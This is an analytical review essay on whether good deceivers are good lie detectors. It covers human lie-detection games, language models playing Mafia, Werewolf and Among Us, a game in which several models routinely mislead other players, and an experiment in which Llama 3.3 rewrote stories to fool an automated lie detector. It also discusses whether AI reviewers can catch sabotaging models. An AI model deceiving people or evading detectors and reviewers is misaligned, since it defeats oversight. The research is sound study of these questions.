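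This replication succeeded, which is odd because the players were right only 51.5% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A correlation is still possible if some players do better than chance and others do worse. Each player judged 64 statements, and if everyone had simply guessed, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 6 percentage points. It was 9.4, so the scores reflected more than guesswork. Some of the extra spread may have come from differences in how hard each group's liars were to detect.

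The correlation of 0.471 is also higher than the limit of 0.39 implied by Bond and DePaulo's figures. Perhaps the game measures judges' skill more reliably than older methods, either because people meet face to face or each player judges so many statements. Otherwise the estimate is probably too high.

By contrast, Semrad, Scott-Parker and Vanags (2022), in *DeceIT and Personality*, found no relationship between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies among 84 Australian undergraduates who played a deception game. They concluded that these are probably two separate skills. A sample of 84 would have about a 90% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the one found in 2012, so a lack of participants is an unlikely explanation for the result.

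Turi's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Dark Personality and Interpersonal Deception in Prison*, describes a version of the game played by 60 members of the public and 80 prisoners in Romania. Turi and four colleagues later published the study in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*. Players sat in groups of six, and the statistical model accounted for this design. Good liars tended to be better detectors among the members of the public (r = −0.28) but not among the prisoners (r = 0.04). *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the prisoners were also less accurate at detecting lies.

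| Study | Players | Correlation (negative means good liars detect better) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, 2012 | 51 adults | −0.35 | −0.57 to −0.08 |
| Wright and colleagues, 2015 | 75 adults | −0.47 | −0.63 to −0.27 |
| Semrad and colleagues, 2022 | 84 students | No relationship found | |
| Turi, 2025 | 60 members of the public | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.02 |
| Turi, 2025 | 80 prisoners | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.27 |

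The study provides only weak evidence that prison removes the connection between lying well and spotting lies. The intervals for the prisoners' and the public's correlations overlap, and a rough test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.06. Face masks also complicate the comparison. Because of the pandemic, all the members of the public wore them, but only 43 of the 80 prisoners did.

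The average of the four correlations in the table, weighted by sample size, is about −0.26. Counting the Australian result as zero reduces it to about −0.20, or 4% of variance. At that level, someone in the better half of liars would have about a 56% chance of being in the better half of detectors. The results vary more than chance would readily explain, so there may be real differences between populations or between versions of the game. The average is still a more cautious guide than the 2012 figure alone.

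### Does practice at lying help?

One explanation for the link is practice. Someone who lies often may learn which signs give a lie away and then notice them in other people. This is how the transfer argument would apply to lying. Wright and colleagues tentatively favour a similar explanation, in which experience gives people an implicit model of deception that they can use both to control their own behaviour and to judge other people's.

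The 2015 study offers some indirect evidence against the idea that practice makes people better at both lying and detecting lies. Players who considered lying more acceptable were better liars (r = −0.245 with the lying score). Wright and colleagues suggest that such people lie more and so get more practice. The researchers found little support for another explanation, that these players felt less guilt and anxiety. If practice improves both skills, these players should also have been better at detecting lies, but acceptance of lying had almost no correlation with detection (r = −0.022). This evidence is indirect because nobody recorded how often the players lied in daily life.

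The prison study provides another indirect test. Turi and the thesis supervisor, Laura Visu-Petra, told Dolan they had wondered whether prison, where people may meet more deception, would strengthen a general ability to deceive and detect. Yet the prisoners detected lies less well than the public. Prisoners who scored higher on a questionnaire about their willingness to deceive for personal gain were also worse detectors (r = −0.22). Turi reports no evidence of this pattern among the members of the public, but their correlation was also −0.22, and the evidence may have fallen short only because their sample was smaller. Prisoners are also an imperfect stand-in for practised deceivers, because only 9 of the 80 were serving sentences for fraud, corruption and similar crimes. However, repeat offenders were slightly better than other prisoners at detecting lies, which supports the idea that practice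 helps.

In *"You can't bullshit a bullshitter" (or can you?)*, Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2021) studied bullshitting, which differs from lying because the speaker may not know or care whether a claim is true. Across three studies with 826 people, those who said they often bullshitted to impress or persuade others were more likely to fall for misleading information, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and analytic thinking. This counts against the idea that frequent bullshitting protects someone from being taken in. However, the finding concerns how often people bullshit, not how well they do it, so it does not contradict a link between skill at producing bullshit and skill at detecting it.

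Perhaps the experience has to be of the right kind. In *My Mum was a cop…*, a doctoral thesis on whether lying is a form of expertise, Kenrick found that a lot of practice was not enough to make someone an expert liar. Expert liars used lies in a focused and strategic way. Kenrick also points out that people get almost no feedback on their everyday lies. Listeners seldom say when they have seen through a lie, so liars struggle to work out what gave them away. The first premise of the transfer argument is therefore doubtful here, because people can tell plenty of lies without learning what makes a lie detectable.

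### Other explanations

Being able to work out what other people think and want could plausibly help with both lying and spotting lies. A liar has to keep track of what the listener knows and will believe, and a judge has to work out what the speaker is trying to achieve. Wright and colleagues note that existing psychological models give this ability a role in both tasks, along with self-control, which a liar needs to hold back the truth. If this is right, practice at lying might not improve detection, and the two skills would be linked because both depend on the same underlying ability. But none of the game studies directly measured how well people understand what others think, and the empathy questionnaires are a poor substitute because they ask people to rate themselves.

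The most specific clue concerns hesitation. In 2012, players took an average of 4.6 seconds to start telling the truth and 6.5 seconds to start lying. Good liars tended to show a smaller gap, though this pattern fell just short of significance in 2012 and was significant only in 2015 (p = 0.04). A player who knows that hesitation gives liars away could answer promptly when lying and listen for delays when judging, so the same knowledge would help with both tasks, as the transfer argument requires. To support this account, researchers would have to show that the best liars also paid the most attention to hesitation when judging, and neither paper reports testing this.

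Chance and the choice of method could also explain much of the link. The two strongest results come from the same laboratory, which used the same game and a similar analysis both times. Turi's result for the public comes from a different laboratory and a more suitable analysis, but its interval only just excludes zero. A weak link among ordinary people seems more likely than no link, but not by much.

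All these games test the correlation claim. They can't test the own-work claim, because players never judged their own lies, or the causal claim, because nobody trained the players to lie. Researchers could test the causal claim by coaching some players in lying while a comparison group practised arguing honestly. After each attempt, they would tell the coached players which lies had failed, which people seldom learn in everyday life.

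## Do language models that deceive well also detect well?

Language models can play lying games like those psychologists run with volunteers. Researchers can run thousands of games cheaply and have the same model play every role. The players don't remember earlier games, so they bring no case knowledge from them.

Most researchers study this question using games with hidden roles. In Mafia (also known as Werewolf), a few players with secret roles kill others at night, and by day everyone discusses who the killers are and votes a player out. In the similar video game Among Us, a few impostors kill crewmates, who try to finish their tasks and vote the impostors out. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that these rules create opposing incentives, since impostors have to deceive to survive and crewmates have to identify them. A model that plays both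 roles in different games therefore gets a score for each skill.

Like the games with people, these games test the correlation claim. General ability is a bigger problem here because one experiment may include both a model that runs on a laptop and the best model a company sells.

### Mini-Mafia

In a full game of Mafia, it is hard to tell whose skill decided the result. Costa and Vicente (2025) reduced the game to a single conversation in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*.

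1. Four players receive secret roles: one mafioso, one detective and two villagers.
2. During the night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is.
3. The three survivors talk for two rounds. The detective knows everything, the mafioso knows only his own role, and the villager knows nothing.
4. Each survivor votes to arrest someone. The town wins if the mafioso is arrested.

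The mafioso and the detective usually vote against each other, so the villager decides the game. Because exactly one of the other two players is the mafioso, a villager gains nothing from being suspicious or trusting in general, which avoids the threshold problem.

Costa and Vicente predict the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, with a short formula:

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The number *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them. Suppose *m* = 0.5 and *d* = 1.5, so the detective is more convincing. If *v* is 2, the logit is −2 and the mafioso wins about 12% of games. If *v* is 0.2, the mafioso wins about 45%, and if *v* is zero, the villager is guessing.

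Ten models played 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations of models and roles. The formula also predicted the results of combinations that Costa and Vicente had held back, with 77% less error than always forecasting even odds. Grok 3 Mini, a small, cheap model, was the best detector, with an accuracy of 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at 50.6%, which is no better than chance. In one game, Claude told the detective that her certainty was compelling and that it was leaning towards believing her, then voted to arrest her.

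An appendix gives the number of games each model won in each role against five fixed sets of opponents, 500 games per role.

| Model | Wins as mafioso (deceiving) | Wins as villager (detecting) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 199 | 357 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 186 | 358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 178 | 272 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 177 | 418 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 163 | 313 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 142 | 289 |
| Mistral 7B | 133 | 278 |
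| GPT-4.1 Mini | 126 | 295 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 105 | 288 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 280 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.49, so better deceivers tended to be better detectors. (The squared differences in rank add up to 84, and Spearman's formula for ten models gives 1 − 6 × 84/990.) With only ten models, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, which is consistent with anything from a weak negative link to a nearly perfect positive one. The result also depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 4, which came third at deceiving and last at detecting. Without it, the correlation would be 0.80.

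General ability probably explains some of the link. The three smallest models (Mistral, Qwen and Llama) are all in the bottom four of both columns, and the correlation among the other seven is 0.39. Models that deceive well also tend to be persuasive when telling the truth, as wins as mafioso have a rank correlation of about 0.67 with wins as detective. With so few models, the difference between 0.67 and 0.49 could easily be chance. But models that lie well in this game may just be good at persuasion, and equally convincing when honest.

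The deception scores are not very stable either. Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with one of 12 words, and the new deception scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the old ones. A model's deception score thus predicted its detection score about as well as it predicted its deception score under a different prompt.

Treating *v* as detecting skill is also a problem, because a high *v* means that the villager responds strongly to whoever argues better. This helps only when the honest player argues better. If we reverse the numbers in the example, so that the mafioso is more convincing (m = 1.5 and d = 0.5), the villager with a *v* of 2 loses 88% of games, while the one with a *v* of 0.2 loses 55%.

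The honest player did argue better in most of these games, and the town won about 65% of them. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception as the detective, never revealing its role in 69.9% of its games. When Grok 3 Mini played both the villager and the mafioso with a Llama detective, the town won only 28 games out of 100, compared with 92 when Grok 3 Mini played all three roles. Llama's own vote may have lost some of those games. Even so, Grok 3 Mini, the best detector in the study, seems to have depended heavily on a competent detective.

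### Does deception improve faster than detection?

Several researchers suspect that as models become more capable, their skill at deceiving grows faster than their skill at detecting. If so, an AI reviewer could fall behind the systems it reviews even if the two skills are correlated. *Lies We Can See* (2026) mentions an early sign of growing skill at deceiving in its survey of earlier work. In a 2023 game called Hoodwinked, stronger models deceived more effectively, mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion. This fits the suggestion that good liars are good advocates.

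In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) adopt the hypothesis that "deception scales more quickly than detection". Their version of Werewolf has eight players: two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who can inspect one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player. Over 100 games, the werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10 and 20 ended without a winner. Players detected deceptive statements with 52% accuracy.

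The werewolves' high win rate is weak evidence of how well they lied, because the rules favour them heavily. If the players voted out someone at random every day, and the doctor never saved anyone, two werewolves among eight players would win about 77% of games.

The accuracy figure has a different weakness, which is that it relies on speakers to label their own statements. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was. Agarwal and colleagues treated the speaker's answer as the truth. But villagers, who have no obvious reason to lie, called 107 of their own 150 statements deceptive (71%), close to the werewolves' 56 out of 74 (76%). Many of the villagers were probably counting caution or omission as deception. A listener who rightly trusted such a villager would be marked wrong.

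The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its abstract gives 7,320 statements and says that werewolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns, while its results give 324 statements and the much higher rate above. At the stated average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would come from ten games, not 100. The detailed counts of right and wrong judgments imply an accuracy of 57% instead of 52%. They also imply a d′ of about 0.33, so the players had some skill, although calling every statement deceptive would have been right 72% of the time. The results can't test the scaling hypothesis because they compare roles, not models of different ability.

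In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave each model a "deception Elo" and a "detection Elo", based on the chess rating system, in which a favorite gains less by winning than it loses by losing. Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others but similar detection ratings. They concluded that frontier models were getting better at deception but not at detection.

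Both ratings depend only on who won. Impostors can win by killing efficiently or by lasting until the time limit, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anybody. There are also two impostors and five crewmates, so a single crewmate's skill affects the result less than a single impostor's. Even if models differed equally in both skills, their detection ratings would probably be closer together than their deception ratings. The best models would then appear to have improved more at deceiving than at detecting.

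*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a more recent master's thesis that studies the same game, suggests the opposite. Its benchmark covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games. At fixed points during meetings, it asks players what they believe, then uses their answers to score detection and deception separately. Ratings based on wins correlated strongly with crewmates' skill at detecting (r = 0.81) but only weakly with impostors' skill at deceiving (r = 0.22). They correlated more with how well impostors survived (r = 0.47). Among open models, larger ones were better at detecting but not at deceiving.

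This is evidence against the claim that deception improves faster, but all 21 models had deception scores slightly below zero when they played against copies of themselves. If no model can deceive well in this game, the scores are unlikely to rise much with model size or correlate strongly with detection skill.

Mirakhor also reports a negative correlation (r = −0.62) between how well models detected impostors and how well they did as impostors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the transfer argument, because these were also games between copies of the same model. If a model is good at finding impostors, its copies will do worse as impostors, and this alone would produce a negative correlation even if the two skills were unrelated.

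Comparing games against copies with games against other models is more informative. Impostors found other models harder to deceive than copies of themselves. If sharing the deceiver's habits helped a player see through a deception, copies should have been harder to fool. The evidence is fairly weak, because win rates hardly changed when the opponent was a different model from the same company, and such models presumably share some habits too.

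The evidence that deception improves faster than detection therefore comes largely from counting wins. Mirakhor's more direct measurements suggest that detection improves faster, at least in a game where deception seldom works.

### Deceivers who doubt honest warnings

A good detector also has to believe people who are telling the truth. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, November 2026) used a game to test this in eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

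Four players each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food and the fourth is a "death room". A player alone in a food room scores 2 points, two players sharing one score 1 each, larger groups score nothing, and anyone in the death room loses a point. One player learns which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The informed player is told in its prompt to maximise its score and that its knowledge is secret, but it isn't told to deceive.

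Informed players behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. More capable models from the same company were not more honest. These figures measure how often models chose to deceive, not how skilfully, and they count staying silent as deception. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld what it knew, while Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another player in 90% of its games.

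In 79 games the informed player was honest, and 237 players received its warning. About half of them voiced doubts by challenging the warning, asking for a justification or wondering aloud whether to believe it. Of the players who voiced doubts, 44% ended up in the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which deceived in every game as informed players, doubted honest warnings 84% and 76% of the time. Their own deceptiveness may not explain these doubts, because GPT-5.6 Terra, the most honest model, also doubted honest warnings 60% of the time.

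These doubts loosely resemble false alarms in signal detection theory, but asking for a reason is a sensible response to a surprising claim, and many players who challenged a warning still followed it. Casey and colleagues analyse scepticism only towards honest informed players, so there is no hit rate to compare with these figures and no way to calculate d′. The models that doubted most could therefore be poor at detecting deception or just more wary in general.

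A variation of the game suggests that players' doubts about warnings had more to do with the situation than with the models. When Casey and colleagues added a sentence telling everyone that one player knew which room was deadly, without saying who, deception collapsed in six of the eight models but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Players also started to heed honest warnings, and the share of honest games in which somebody entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4% (one game in 229). The added sentence helped these players more than whatever they knew about deceiving. In the original version, players had no reason to think that anyone could know where the danger was, so they had some reason to doubt a warning.

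### Making lies look true without knowing what marks a lie

An experiment from October 2026 casts doubt on the transfer argument's first premise, that making good fakes requires knowing what gives them away. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues asked people and a language model to make an automated lie detector mistake lies for truths and truths for lies.

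The researchers first trained the detector on short personal stories, some recalled from life and others invented. It classified 78% of new stories correctly, with an AUROC of 0.86. Each attacker then received a story that the detector had classified correctly and with confidence, and had to rewrite it to change the classification while keeping the story's meaning and approximate length. Attackers had up to ten tries and saw the detector's classification and confidence after each one. After exclusions, the analysis covered 223 people and 278 runs of the task by Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

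| Attacker | Made a lie read as true | Made a truth read as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

Results on the second task suggest that Llama 3.3 did not understand lies far better than people did, although results on the first task alone would suggest that it did. An attacker who knows what marks a lie should be able to add those marks as well as remove them.

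The changes in wording support this reading. Psychologists expect memories of real events to contain more sensory and contextual detail and fewer words about thinking than invented ones. People raised a score for such detail when disguising a lie and lowered it when disguising a truth. Llama 3.3 raised the score by about the same amount whatever the goal (2.3 points for lies and 2.6 for truths), and cut words about thinking both times. It seems to have rewritten both kinds of story the same way, which happened to make them look true.

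Pfründer and colleagues tested whether any rewriting would fool the detector by asking the same model to paraphrase the stories without mentioning lies or detectors. The detector classified 35.4% of these paraphrased lies as true, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when the model was trying to fool it. The instructions to fool the detector therefore helped, but rewriting alone would have produced about two thirds of the first-attempt success.

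The detector's AUROC also fell less after the model's attacks (to 0.77) than after people's (to 0.59). Llama 3.3 made nearly every story look true to the detector, but real stories still tended to look truer than invented ones. Attacks ended as soon as the verdict changed, so many successful lies probably only just crossed the threshold, and a stricter threshold would have caught some of them.

One objection is that the main comparison used a single open model with a single prompt. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and is far behind the best current models, and the prompt contained no examples or advice about what makes a story look invented. A stronger model, or the same one with a few examples, might succeed in both directions. Pfründer and colleagues did try two other open models with the same prompt before choosing Llama 3.3, and both also did worse with truths:

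| Model | Average fall in the detector's confidence: lies | Average fall: truths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 60 points | 10 points |
| Gemma 4 | 46 points | 10 points |
| Qwen 3 | 35 points | 17 points |

The imbalance is much smaller for Qwen 3, so its size depends on the model. Developers also train such models to be honest and helpful, which may have made them reluctant or unable to write text that sounds dishonest, regardless of what they know about lies.

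Another reason for caution is that the detector was only 51% to 59% accurate on four other collections of truths and lies, including hotel reviews and courtroom testimony. It had therefore mostly learned a pattern that distinguishes real from invented stories in one dataset, and a model that fails to imitate that pattern may still understand lying.

Still, the experiment clearly shows that the first premise does not always hold. Llama 3.3 got nine in ten lies past this judge, mostly by making changes it would have made to any text. Pfründer and colleagues asked neither the people nor the model to judge which stories were true. Adding that task would show whether people's better grasp of what marks a lie also makes them better at detecting lies, or whether they can use it only when writing.

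## What a forger knows and what a detector needs to know

Llama 3.3 got lies past a detector without seeming to know what marks a lie. The transfer argument is stronger for a forger that knows exactly what its own fakes are like, but even this forger has only half the knowledge a detector needs.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a royal office wrote letters in three colours of ink, and a forger copies everything about them perfectly except how often each colour appears.

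| Ink | Share of genuine letters | Share of forged letters | Forged ÷ genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Brown | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Blue | 10% | 30% | 3.00 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, the probability of each ink color among forgeries divided by its probability among genuine letters. Blue ink is three times as common among the forgeries, so it is evidence that a letter is forged. Black or brown ink is weak evidence that a letter is genuine.

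The forger knows the shares of forged letters, since these are its own habits. The shares of genuine letters are reference knowledge, which an archivist has and a forger may lack. A forger without it might flag the letters that look most like its usual work, which are the black ones. If half of all the letters are forged, this rule catches 50% of the forgeries but also flags 60% of the genuine letters, so the forger is right about 45% of the time. Tossing a coin would be better. (The forger would score 55% if it also flagged blue letters, its second most common kind, but nothing it knows would tell it to stop there.)

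A judge who knows how common each ink color is among forgeries and among genuine letters flags only the blue letters. This rule catches 30% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine letters, so the judge is right 60% of the time, more often than with any other rule based on ink.

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that this approach works in general. Of all the rules with a given false-alarm rate, the one that flags the items with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most fakes. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this result to machine-written text.

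The odds that a blue letter is forged also depend on how common forgeries are. They equal the odds that any letter is forged multiplied by the likelihood ratio, here 3, so they are 3 to 1 if half of all letters are forged but only 3 to 99 if 1% are.

An archivist who knew only the genuine shares, and flagged whichever ink was rarest among genuine letters, would also flag the blue ones and score 60%. In this example, reference knowledge is enough by itself, while knowledge of the fakes is worse than useless by itself. The result reverses if a cautious forger avoids rare inks and makes 70% of its letters black, 28% brown and 2% blue. Blue ink is then a sign that a letter is genuine. The archivist who still flags blue letters scores 46%, while the forger who flags black letters scores 55%, the best possible result.

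### When the forger improves

Suppose the first forger improves and now writes 58% of its letters in black ink, 28% in brown and 14% in blue. The best rule is still to flag the blue letters, but this now catches 14% of the forgeries and flags 10% of the genuine letters. The judge is right 52% of the time, and no detector that relies only on ink color can do better.

This limit applies to the forger too. It knows its own proportions exactly, but unless it remembers making a particular letter, it can be right at most 52% of the time. If its forgeries matched the genuine proportions, it could only guess which letters were forged. So as a maker improves, its fakes become harder for everyone to detect, including the maker. This counts against the own-work claim, which is that makers detect their own fakes better than equally able outsiders do.

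The improved forger may do much better with other forgers' letters. Its own proportions are now close to the genuine ones, so it can use them as reference knowledge. Given letters from a forger who still uses the old proportions, it could divide that forger's shares by its own. This gives ratios of 0.86 for black, 0.71 for brown and 2.14 for blue, which rank the colours in the same order as the true ratios. It would flag the blue letters and score 60%, which is as high as any expert would score.

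This works only if the improved forger knows roughly what the other forger makes, which is a weaker form of the transfer argument's third premise. It must also treat resemblance to its own work as a sign that a letter is genuine. The unskilled forger at the start did the opposite and scored 45%.

### A limit on every detector

The quantity that fell when the forger improved is the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and forged letters. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, which is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2 for the first forger and 0.04 for the improved one. It is 0 if genuine and forged items have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

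TV is also the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any rule can achieve. Flagging blue letters gave rates of 30% and 10%, a gap of 0.2. So when half of the items are fake, the highest possible share of correct answers is (1 + TV)/2, or 60% for the first forger and 52% for the improved one. A better algorithm can approach this ceiling but can't pass it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, stresses that the ceiling depends on the evidence and not on how good the detector is.

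Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, the measure that covers all thresholds at once:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any false-alarm rate *x*, the hit rate can be at most *x* + TV, and it can't exceed 1. On a plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate, every detector's curve must therefore stay out of a triangle in the top left corner whose two shorter sides have length 1 − TV. The plot has an area of 1 and the triangle (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting the triangle's area from the plot's gives the formula.

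| TV | Highest AUROC the formula allows |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.89 | 0.99 |

The requirements are strict when false alarms do serious harm. A university might want to catch 90% of machine-written essays while accusing no more than 1% of honest students. The difference between those rates is 0.89, so the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing must be at least 0.89, which means the two distributions can overlap very little.

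The formula gives an upper limit on AUROC that even the best detector may not reach. For the first forger, ranking letters by likelihood ratio gives an AUROC of 0.615, below the 0.68 that the formula allows. Chakraborty and colleagues say that a likelihood-ratio detector reaches the limit for any pair of distributions, but this is true only of its total error at the best threshold, not of its AUROC.

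For real text, the ceiling on detection falls as machine writing gets closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the distance between the two shrinks as models improve. They trained small networks on an artificial language whose probabilities they knew, and the larger networks came closer to those probabilities. They also estimated the distance between web pages and text from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that it fell as the model grew. To make this second estimate feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This can hide differences between two kinds of text, so the true distances may be larger and may shrink more slowly.

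GPT-2 did little except imitate its training text. Developers now train models to be helpful assistants, which may make the models' writing less like what people typically write, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily imitate human writing more closely.

### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the limit is much less discouraging when a detector has more than one sample. Their example is a social media account that belongs to either a person or a bot. Hundreds of posts can provide a lot of evidence about which it is, even if each post provides little.

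The same thing happens with the letters. Suppose a judge receives a bundle that is either all genuine or all forged. Against the first forger, the judge can reach 60% accuracy with one letter and 90% with about 25. Against the improved forger, the judge needs about 430 letters to reach 90%. The number required grows roughly with 1/TV², and some number is enough as long as TV is above zero.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on real text, where a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. In theory, if the detector's scores follow bell curves, a second independent passage should raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something else about the pairs probably helped.

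Schnell points out that the two results are compatible, because one is about how similar the sources are and the other is about how much evidence a detector has. The reply helps only when many samples share a source and are all fake or all genuine. A teacher with a single essay can't use it. Neither can a code reviewer whose colleague hides one fault among a thousand honest changes, because pooling the changes would obscure the fault.

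### Whose writing is genuine?

The ceiling and the reply both assume that the detector knows what genuine items are like. Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a university usually doesn't know this. Anyone can ask a language model for thousands of essays and learn how it writes, but each student writes differently, and the examiner seldom knows how a particular student writes.

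Suppose that 10% of students write so much like the machine that the total variation distance between their essays and the machine's is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays, because the two rates can't differ by more than 0.05. It would therefore falsely accuse at least 7.5% of all honest students, or 750 in a university of 10,000. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

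Some evidence suggests the problem is real. Schnell recounts a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by people writing in English as a second language. Several early detectors relied on how predictable a text is to a language model, and these essays were predictable too.

For public language models, then, a forger's knowledge is easy to get, but detectors lack reference knowledge. The reverse may be true for sabotaged code. Honest code is plentiful, but a company may have no examples of the faults that a sabotaging model would hide. A reviewer that knows how to hide such faults would be more useful there, if it could predict what another saboteur would do.

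### Generative adversarial networks

People sometimes mention generative adversarial networks (GANs) as proof that forging and detecting go together. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced them and compared the two parts of a GAN to counterfeiters and police who make each other better. The parts are separate neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into fakes, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is real. Training repeats these steps:

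1. The generator makes a batch of fakes.
2. The training program shows the discriminator these fakes and a batch of real pictures, and adjusts its weights so that it labels them more accurately.
3. The generator makes another batch, and the program adjusts the generator's weights so that the discriminator is more likely to label its fakes as real.

If the discriminator had unlimited capacity and training, its answer for a picture *x* would be

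D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data is the probability of the picture among real ones and p_g is its probability among the generator's fakes. To see why, consider all the times when *x* appears. The training rewards the discriminator with log D(x) when the picture is real and log(1 − D(x)) when it is fake. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities of the real and fake versions, the total reward is *a* log D + *b* log(1 − D), which is highest when D = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

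This is the likelihood ratio in another form, since D equals 1/(1 + the ratio). In the letters example, the ideal discriminator would give blue letters a 0.25 chance of being genuine against the first forger (0.1/0.4) and 0.42 against the improved one (0.1/0.24). If the forger matched the genuine proportions, every letter would get 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the ideal version of the training game ends there, with the generator matching the genuine data exactly and the discriminator only able to guess.

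The arrangement is poor support for the transfer argument because neither network has both skills. The discriminator can't make pictures, and the generator can't judge them because it only takes in random numbers and puts out pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues list as a disadvantage that the generator contains no explicit p_g(x), so it can't provide the probability that it would make a given picture. It also never sees a real picture, and learns only from how the discriminator's output would change if its fakes were slightly different.

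GANs show that a detector can improve by training on fakes, but a GAN's discriminator trains against only one generator. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* that the discriminator usually trains on the generator's latest fakes and forgets how to recognise older ones. In their demonstration, the real data form eight clusters in a circle. The generator imitates one cluster until the discriminator learns to detect those fakes, then moves to the next. When it eventually returns to the first cluster, the discriminator no longer recognises the fakes.

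A discriminator that has finished training against a very good generator may be a poor detector. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) points out that the best discriminator against a perfect generator gives every picture a 0.5 probability of being real, so it doesn't need to retain any useful information about pictures. *Identification of Deep Network Generated Images Using Disparities in Color Components* (2018) tested discriminators on pictures from new generators of the same design, trained on different photographs. The discriminators did much worse than detectors based on hand-chosen features such as colour statistics.

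Detectors trained separately can do far better. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, trained many copies of StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, from different random starting points. They then trained new detectors on the finished generators' pictures. Detectors trained on one generator were unreliable on the others, but those trained on several became extremely accurate on generators that weren't used in their training. The discriminators had evidently left similar flaws uncorrected in the different generators.

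This supports the third premise for makers of the same design, since what the detectors learned from some makers' fakes also applied to fakes from the rest. But the detectors learned it by comparing many makers' fakes with real photographs, without having made any fakes themselves.

### A model and its copy

Unlike a GAN, a language model uses one network both to write text and to assign probabilities to it. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build a detector from image models with the same property. The method starts with two copies of a trained model. It keeps one copy fixed to generate fakes and trains the other so that the ratio of the two copies' probabilities distinguishes real pictures from those fakes. In the ideal case, the trained copy's probabilities match the distribution of real pictures, and this ratio is the likelihood ratio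 that a perfect detector would use, inverted so that the genuine probability is on top.

Although this seems to combine the forger and the detector, the detector can only guess at the start, because the copies are identical and the ratio is 1 for every picture. The real pictures make the copies diverge. Zheng and colleagues also used detection to improve production, which is the reverse of what the transfer argument describes. On a standard collection of small pictures, a score for how much a model's pictures differ from real ones fell from 1.79 to 1.30 with their method.

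Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, analysed a more extreme version in which the program replaces the fixed copy after every training step. The model then never gets better than chance at telling real data from its copy's fakes, because the copy is always identical to it. It still learns to imitate the data, and Goodfellow shows mathematically that all of the expected improvement comes from the real examples.

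A language model that writes according to its best estimate of human writing is in the same position. If someone asks whether it or a person wrote a text, it estimates that both would have produced that text with the same probability. To tell them apart, it needs independent information about human writing, or about how its own writing goes wrong.

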